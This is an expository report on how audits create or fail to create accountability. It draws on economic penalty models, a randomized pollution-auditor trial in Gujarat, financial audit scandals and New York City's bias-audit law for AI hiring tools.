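A weak audit can be worse than none. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argued that audits that are inadequate or lack clear standards give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues warn that current approaches can do active harm. They think that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits undermine other efforts.

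The vendor's expected losses show how this could happen. Suppose there is no audit, but there is a 20% chance that a journalist will expose the gap, and exposure would cost the vendor $2.5 million in contracts. The expected loss is $500,000, so the vendor retrains the tool. Now suppose the vendor can buy a clean certificate that would persuade half of those customers to stay despite the story. The expected loss falls to $250,000, which is no longer enough to justify retraining, so the vendor keeps the faulty tool.

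Supporters of audits accept most of this but draw a different conclusion. Raji and colleagues compare careless AI audits with corporate social responsibility ratings, whose vague subject matter lets certificates become "cheap talk". They want rules on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, which standard applies and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims. These measures address the concern about false assurance if customers read more than the word "certified", but they don't stop an auditor that follows the rules from slanting its findings.

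### AI Now's objection to relying on audits

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the broader argument in 2023 that even honest audits can entrench the companies they examine.

Part of the argument is that a rich company can absorb the procedures and documents an audit requires as a cost of doing business. Large technology companies have published their own audit tools and templates, and the industry has supported voluntary frameworks over binding rules. Where the standard is vague, whoever conducts the audit can steer it towards less threatening questions. The institute cites Goodman and Tréhu's example of the accounting firm Deloitte, which proposed using its own methods for Europe's platform audits where none were specified.

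The institute also fears that lawmakers who have passed an audit requirement will feel less need for firm prohibitions or limits on a company's business model. An audit of the fraud score, for example, would check whether the tool freezes payments fairly, but not whether an agency should freeze anyone's payments based on a score. The institute further objects that participation and data-access schemes shift the work of finding harm onto researchers and affected communities, who have the least money to do it.

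Supporters of audits can point to Raji and colleagues, who noted in 2022 that outside scrutiny had already contributed to lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums and the withdrawal or redesign of systems. Audits and prohibitions can also support each other. If a state banned automatic freezes, someone would still have to check whether agencies had stopped, and the ban would give the auditor a much clearer standard than fairness. The AI Now Institute itself prefers regulators' inspections, which check whether a clearly stated rule has been broken, to broad audits.

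 The institute accepts that more visibility into AI systems is valuable, so much of the disagreement is about where lawmakers should spend their effort.

Audits could also entrench large companies by burdening small ones. A $200,000 audit costs a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups might decide not to launch a product. A size threshold like the one in Illinois largely removes this problem, but it doesn't address the argument that audits displace other laws. That argument is hard to test because nobody can observe which laws a legislature would have passed without the option of audits.

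### How penalties can backfire

Raising penalties to strengthen audits can make companies less willing to look for faults. In a 1994 article that Polinsky and Shavell cite, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued that corporate criminal liability can have perverse effects because a firm that polices its own staff also produces evidence against itself. The auditors and lawyers who blamed fear of liability for companies' reluctance to test were describing the same incentive.

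Polinsky and Shavell propose lower fines for those who report their own violations. A vendor with a 30% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected fine of $300,000. Fining it $290,000 if it comes forward makes reporting slightly cheaper than staying silent and barely weakens the deterrent. Some statutes go further than a discount and offer immunity. A discount helps with faults the vendor already knows about. To make vendors look for other faults, the law has to require testing or penalise vendors that don't test.

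Companies may also hide what they find. Brundage and colleagues note that media backlash after a disclosed incident can lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions. Concealment therefore needs its own, heavier penalty. If investigators uncover hidden records half the time, a company that would pay $1 million for the fault must face more than $2 million if caught hiding it, so that concealment has the higher expected cost.

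Heavier penalties also make a lenient auditor more valuable to the vendor being audited. A vendor facing $50,000 in fines will not pay much for a false clean report, but one facing $1.8 million might. Raising the vendor's penalty without raising the auditor's chance of being caught therefore makes it more tempting for the auditor to lie.

Vague standards cause a different problem because they lead auditors to make mistakes. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the deterrent effect of a fine shrinks by the sum of two error rates: the share of guilty parties who escape and the share of innocent ones who are punished. If auditors pass 20% of faulty tools and fail 20% of sound ones, a $1 million fine deters like a $600,000 fine. If the standard is so vague that auditors may as well toss a coin, no fine deters anyone, because fixing the tool does not improve the vendor's chances of passing. A vague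 standard may instead lead companies to take excessive precautions or abandon a useful product.

Larger penalties may also fail to reduce violations if inspectors respond by inspecting less, an objection known as the paradox of penalties. Suppose that an inspector finds inspections costly and can choose how often to inspect. If the fine is $1 million, a vendor facing a $400,000 repair is indifferent between repairing and waiting when the chance of inspection is 40%. If the fine is $4 million, that chance falls to 10%. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects less often, and the rate of violations stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that in laboratory experiments higher punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders respond to it more than the theory predicts. A law that requires an audit every year removes the inspector's choice, unless the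 regulator can choose how many findings to ignore.

### Assumptions that need evidence

These models depend on quantities that few people have measured for AI. The least certain is R, the business a company loses after a bad published audit. In the vendor's case, publication worked if R was $600,000 but not if it was $100,000. Measuring R would require tracking companies' customers as well as the faults after publication.

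Companies also don't know their chance of being caught, so they act on an estimate. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people may be slow to notice that enforcement has increased. Under a new audit law with no published penalties, a company's lawyers can only guess at the chance of detection, and two companies with identical tools may guess differently.

The formula also treats a company as one person. A product manager who pays for retraining out of this year's budget may have moved on by the time a fine arrives. In Polinsky and Shavell's standard result, a firm facing the right penalty will give its employees the right incentives, but only if it can monitor them and write suitable contracts.

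Some people fix faults because they think it is right. Polinsky and Shavell accept that guilt and disapproval can control some conduct without legal penalties, though they expect large private gains to often outweigh both. If engineers and executives commonly act on such motives, an audit without penalties will do more than the formula predicts, by revealing faults they had missed.

Nobody knows how often anyone exposes an auditor's false report, or what happens to the auditor's business afterwards. The 5% chance in the example was a guess, and nobody can measure the real rate without regular back-checks.

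## Experiments and failures in older audit markets

Nobody regularly rechecks the work of AI auditors, but economists have rechecked the work of pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that began in 2009. The researchers measured how often auditors misreported and tested whether different terms of work made them more truthful. Their evidence is unusually strong because a lottery decided which factories got the new kind of audit, and they also measured what the factories emitted afterwards.

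### The old system in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, the research funder that supported the trial. In response, the High Court required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

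The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and it could close a factory that filed no report.

These rules did not produce honest audits. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. About three in ten factories in the trial filed no report in a given year.

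### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to accept the result.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
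3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot in the factory and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

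Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. The visits showed how the auditors at those factories behaved when they had no reason to expect a check.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

| Readings in the last season of the trial | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
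| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about five points. The old auditors cheated on particle readings by placing most factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, presumably because a narrow pass looks less suspicious than a perfect one. They reported 7% of factories as over the particle limit, while the back-checks found 59%.

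The new system changed how the same firms reported, and did not just attract more honest people. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparisons within the same firm over the two years show that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system. Some false reporting continued, as the particle figures show.

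About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves, excluding those where they were also testing more frequent government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

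The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from factories that were far above it. This may be because the regulator punished large violations much more often. According to its records, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. The factories with the most to fear from a truthful report cut their pollution the most, as the theory of expected penalties predicts. But the researchers did not vary the penalties, and the dirtiest factories may also have been able to cut pollution most cheaply.

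By the researchers' tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Why the trial cannot show which part worked

Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, so any part of it could have caused a difference between the groups. Testing each part separately and in every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few per group to give clear answers.

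Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another, as random assignment and back-checks do in theory. For example, an auditor given only higher pay might keep the money without auditing any better.

Two findings give some evidence about individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. The timing makes it plausible that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed for that group then. During the surprise visits under the old system, auditors whose readings had recently been checked also became more accurate, which suggests that back-checks matter.

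The payment change both broke the financial link between factory and auditor and nearly doubled the average fee. The money came from research funds, so the trial did not test the industry-funded pool that most proposals for pooled fees describe.

Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. As of 2019, however, 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. The trial never tested this combination, which lacks the repeat measurements that would show whether it works.

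The same thing could happen nationally. Rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and allow the government to debar auditors who falsify data, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards are vacant, so it is unclear who would act on a truthful report.

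### Public inspection of financial auditors

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), accounting firms reviewed one another. PCAOB staff now re-examine a selection of audits every year at the largest firms and at least every three years at the others. Because inspections were not assigned at random, researchers have looked for accidental differences in where and when they began.

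The board is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Governments that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

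The benefit of inspection seems to extend to audits the board cannot inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work for companies without a US listing in 55 countries and found that it improved after the auditor's first inspection.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether inspections of auditors made investors trust companies' accounts more. If they did, share prices should move further when companies announce unexpectedly good or bad earnings. Inspections started at different times for different auditors, and the researchers compared price movements before and after. The response to earnings news rose by almost 20% after inspections began. The board phased in inspections of small auditors over three years, and the researchers found a similar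 pattern among them, which makes it less likely that another part of the 2002 law caused the change. The result shows that investors trusted the accounts more, though that trust may have been misplaced. Two of the three researchers had held advisory or research posts at the board.

Inspections can also show auditors where they can work less. Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that after inspectors faulted an audit, the audit firm put more effort into that client and into other clients of the same office or partner. After a clean inspection, effort on that client and the quality of its financial reporting both fell. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that staff could often predict which audits their firm would pick for internal inspection and concentrated their effort there. The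 back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they were unannounced and covered randomly chosen readings.

An inspector can also weaken. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). EY's share fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Over roughly the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced most of the board's members. The new chairman is a retired EY partner, according to Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026). The board's 2026 budget is 9.4% below the previous year's, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

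The blog post suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Part of its evidence is that the four firms' reports carried dates spread over nine weeks instead of the usual single date. The audits may instead have improved, which is how *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the profession's own Center for Audit Quality, interprets falling deficiency rates. The rate could also fall if the board changed which audits it selects. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the draft findings are confidential by law. An AI "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would have the same problem unless it had to publish more.

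### Publishing food hygiene results

Restaurant hygiene grades are a common example of how publication alone can change behaviour. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose, customers began responding to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

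The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with more data and pointed out that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same decline.

The grades can also be uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection. Ho also found no visible reduction in illness after the city introduced grades.

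Publishing the scores probably made restaurants care about them. The effect on food safety depended on whether the scores measured safety and whether inspectors kept giving bad grades when those grades could drive customers away.

### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for non-audit work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the following month.

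The criminal case against Andersen was about destroyed evidence, not the quality of its audits. Its staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The fine was only $500,000, but clients had started leaving before the trial, and a firm with about 85,000 staff worldwide collapsed less than ten months after Enron's admission. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

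Andersen lost its other clients, as the reputation theory of auditing predicts for a discredited auditor, but the prospect of that loss had not kept it honest. The damage to its reputation is also hard to separate from the effect of the criminal charge, since few public companies could risk having an auditor that might lose its licence. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced public inspections of audit firms.

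### TÜV Rheinland after the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for most of the 2000s. About 300,000 women around the world received its implants. Under EU rules, PIP had hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to approve its quality system. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2006, all announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants.

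A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013. That same year, a French court held the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In May 2021, eleven years after the discovery, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to victims. A German claimant lost her case, in which the EU's Court of Justice had advised in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland kept its authority to certify medical devices.

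The auditor in this case could argue that it had done everything the standard required, so the EU changed the standard. The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and a 2017 regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years, along with tests of product samples.

### EY after Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts, but the money did not exist. EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash to confirm the balances.

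The Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. The fraud collapsed in June 2020, after a special investigation by KPMG failed to verify the company's profits and EY, its auditor, refused to approve its latest accounts.

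Almost three years later, in April 2023, the German audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors. EY's German business, which had revenue of more than €2 billion a year, kept its existing clients except for a few, such as Commerzbank, that chose to leave. A 2021 German law barred companies from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years, raised the caps on auditors' liability and gave the financial regulator more power to investigate accounts.

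None of these three frauds came to light through a routine check on the auditor. That does not prove such checks are useless, because a bad audit that is caught early rarely leads to a famous scandal. The cases also show that penalties can be out of proportion to the failure. Andersen lost its business over shredded documents, while EY paid a small fine for failing to detect that €1.9 billion was missing.

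### What carries over to AI

The same auditors reported differently under different terms. This is probably the finding that applies best to other audit markets, because it does not depend on anything specific to pollution. The failure of Gujarat's old safeguards was not specific to pollution either. Qualifications, a three-year limit and the threat of losing a licence did little while factories chose their auditors and nobody checked the readings. Rules for licensing AI auditors could fail in the same way.

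Back-checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same outlet with the same instruments and compare the result with the legal limit. Some AI audits come close. A second auditor could rerun the benefits agency's fraud score on the same year of claims and count the wrongful freezes again, if the law defines a wrongful freeze and the vendor has kept the version the first auditor examined. The two auditors might still disagree about which claimants were honest.

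Auditors assessing whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate have no measurement equivalent to a chimney reading. Raji and colleagues found specific standards in nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other fields, while Brundage and colleagues say that standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are still in their early stages. When a standard is loose, a back-checker's disagreement with the auditor does not prove that the auditor lied. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for guessing the back-checker's opinions.

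Inspectors can disagree even when they apply an established code. In another study by Ho, *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), pairs of food inspectors around Seattle visited restaurants together and scored them separately. They disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. The health department used the disagreements to write clearer guidance. A supervisor of AI auditors could do the same before it starts punishing anyone.

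AI systems also change faster than factories. The typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, when the factory was still much the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A back-checker would therefore need a preserved copy of the audited version, including the surrounding software and settings.

Random assignment requires enough auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would also give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

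Gujarat's factories also had reason to fear a bad report, because the board had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. An equally truthful AI audit may have less effect if it goes to a regulator that has never punished anyone.

A shortage of auditors also makes them difficult to punish. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, and barring EY outright would have left big German companies with three to choose from. A regulator with only three or four qualified AI auditors would hesitate to ban one, and the auditors would know this. Fines on individual auditors and published back-check results would be easier to use, because neither takes an auditor out of the market.

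## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Unlike Gujarat's regulator, which knew which factories had to submit audits, the city has no equivalent list for hiring software.

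### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. A program that ranks CVs can qualify, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet does not. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the output meets this test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

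Two banks could lease the same CV-ranking program, yet only one might need a yearly audit. If the first bank gives the program's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and grades and references 30% each, it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the second gives 35% to the score, 35% to a recruiter's own reading of the CV and 30% to references, it does not need one, because the recruiter's reading counts as much as the score. An outsider would have to see each bank's internal procedures to know whether the law applies.

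In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 comments from DCWP's last consultation on the rules, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked to keep it, and it stayed. DCWP could not have deleted the phrase, which comes from the law, but it could have interpreted it more broadly.

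### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who moved forward. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The rules require both figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The table shows some results for an invented employer with 400 applicants.

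| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |
| White men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.78 |
| Black men | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.78 |
| Black women | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.56 |

Women have an impact ratio of 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants also gives 0.75. The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race because neither figure shows how badly Black women fared.

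Under federal discrimination law, a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.75, as a sign that a selection method may be discriminating. The employer can still justify the method, for example by showing that it measures something the job requires. An employer can also lose in court with a ratio above 0.8.

Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no pass mark. The hypothetical employer complies once it publishes its figures, and it can then keep using the program unchanged. In one example in the city's rules, a "culture fit" score puts 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The rules do not require the employer in that example to act on this result. Other discrimination laws still apply, but somebody has to bring a case under them.

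The ratio can also miss what a tool does in practice. If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all candidates, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 100 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the audit does not have to include it.

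Missing data can make a tool look fairer than it is. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. They found that a tool's ratio could often fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. For example, a tool that selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.85. If it also rejects 20 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio is 0.71.

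Employers that use the same tool can share one audit of their combined data. This helps when a single employer has too few applicants for a meaningful test, but better results at other companies can hide poor results at one.

### What auditors said about the work

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor, as in other auditee-pays arrangements. The rules don't require the auditor to hold any qualification or licence. The law places its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor who gets the figures wrong doesn't violate it.

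Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about what this was like between July and December 2023. They invited 42 people, and not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part.

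Auditors often had difficulty getting data because the law binds the employer, but the vendor usually has the data. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the records. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors.

Even when auditors received data, it could be poor. According to Groves and colleagues, the rules forbid auditors to guess candidates' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often inferred both from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half female. An auditor said the guidance on sampling was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Nobody in the interviews admitted to doing this, but a published ratio would not reveal it.

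Interviewees also disagreed about who counts as independent. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's organisation, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough. The final rules exclude anyone who works for the employer, so those audits look invalid. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew, and several sold advice alongside the audit. Two firms refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. They also said that broader advice on responsible AI, such as ethics training and help with managing data, paid better than helping with audits alone.

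Most interviewees liked the law's aim but thought it was ineffective. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Auditors did report some benefits. One said that clients went through something like the stages of grief when they saw their results, from denial to acceptance. Another said that the audits persuaded ordinary staff that they could have a say in how their company used AI. These are auditors' impressions of their own clients and do not show that anyone changed a tool.

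### What candidates learn

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer can include it in the job advertisement, send it by post or email, or place it on the jobs section of its website.

Candidates can ask for another selection process, but DCWP's rules state that the law does not require employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to "opt out." Candidates who need an accommodation for a disability may have a claim under other laws, but others who apply cannot be sure of avoiding the tool.

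For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices. In the autumn of 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

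| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The employers mostly came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed after an application. They probably also missed some documents on the websites, since a follow-up survey of employers found two more audit reports, but a real applicant would probably miss them as well. In unsuccessful searches, students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers put the information in the website's footer, and others mixed it in with privacy policies and diversity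 statements.

None of the audit reports that were found explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The rules do not require even an explanation that a lower ratio means a less equal result. Employers also do not have to publish figures for their human recruiters, so a woman who reads that a tool's ratio is 0.75 cannot tell whether the recruiters' ratio would be 0.9 or 0.6.

The 2022 field scan recommended notice as a first step towards opting out or appealing, but candidates in New York may not be able to do either. Wright and colleagues review research from other fields, which gives little reason to expect much from notice alone. Disclosure helps some people in some circumstances, but it can also backfire. For instance, statements that an employer welcomes minority applicants can reduce the number who apply. This evidence concerns other kinds of notice, and nobody has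 measured how candidates respond to New York's.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The compliance rate among the 391 employers is unknown, because nobody knows how many of them needed an audit. The 18 audits would mean a rate of 90% if only 20 employers used tools that the law covers, 6% if 300 did, and 5% if all 391 did.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, only some of which are violations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that it does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or keeping its audit secret. It may send its notices by email, or have posted everything somewhere obscure. Of the 26 employers that completed the follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not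 apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check these claims.

Later searches had the same difficulty. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits, and found them for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The gap is suspicious, but much of that software may fall outside the city's definition, so it doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

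The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors posted each year's report over the last one at the same web address. Without copies of the old reports, nobody can tell whether a tool improved.

### Good results get published

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Either the tools produced fairly similar results across groups, or the bad results were not made public.

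Some evidence supports the second explanation. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

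There are other possible reasons for the good figures. Vendors know about the four-fifths rule and may design their tools to meet it. Employers with poor results may have stopped using the tools for New York jobs. One company in the survey said it kept such tools out of its New York hiring to comply with the law, though that does not show that its results were poor. The rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish the group's size and selection rate. Auditors left out a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

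An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to publish it, because publishing complies with the city's law but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that such a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines, but the settlement they cite was for $365,000, which is less than the most the city could fine a company for a year of violations. A class action by thousands of rejected applicants could cost far more. A company's lawyers may also think a lawsuit over a published ratio is much more likely than a fine for publishing nothing.

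### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

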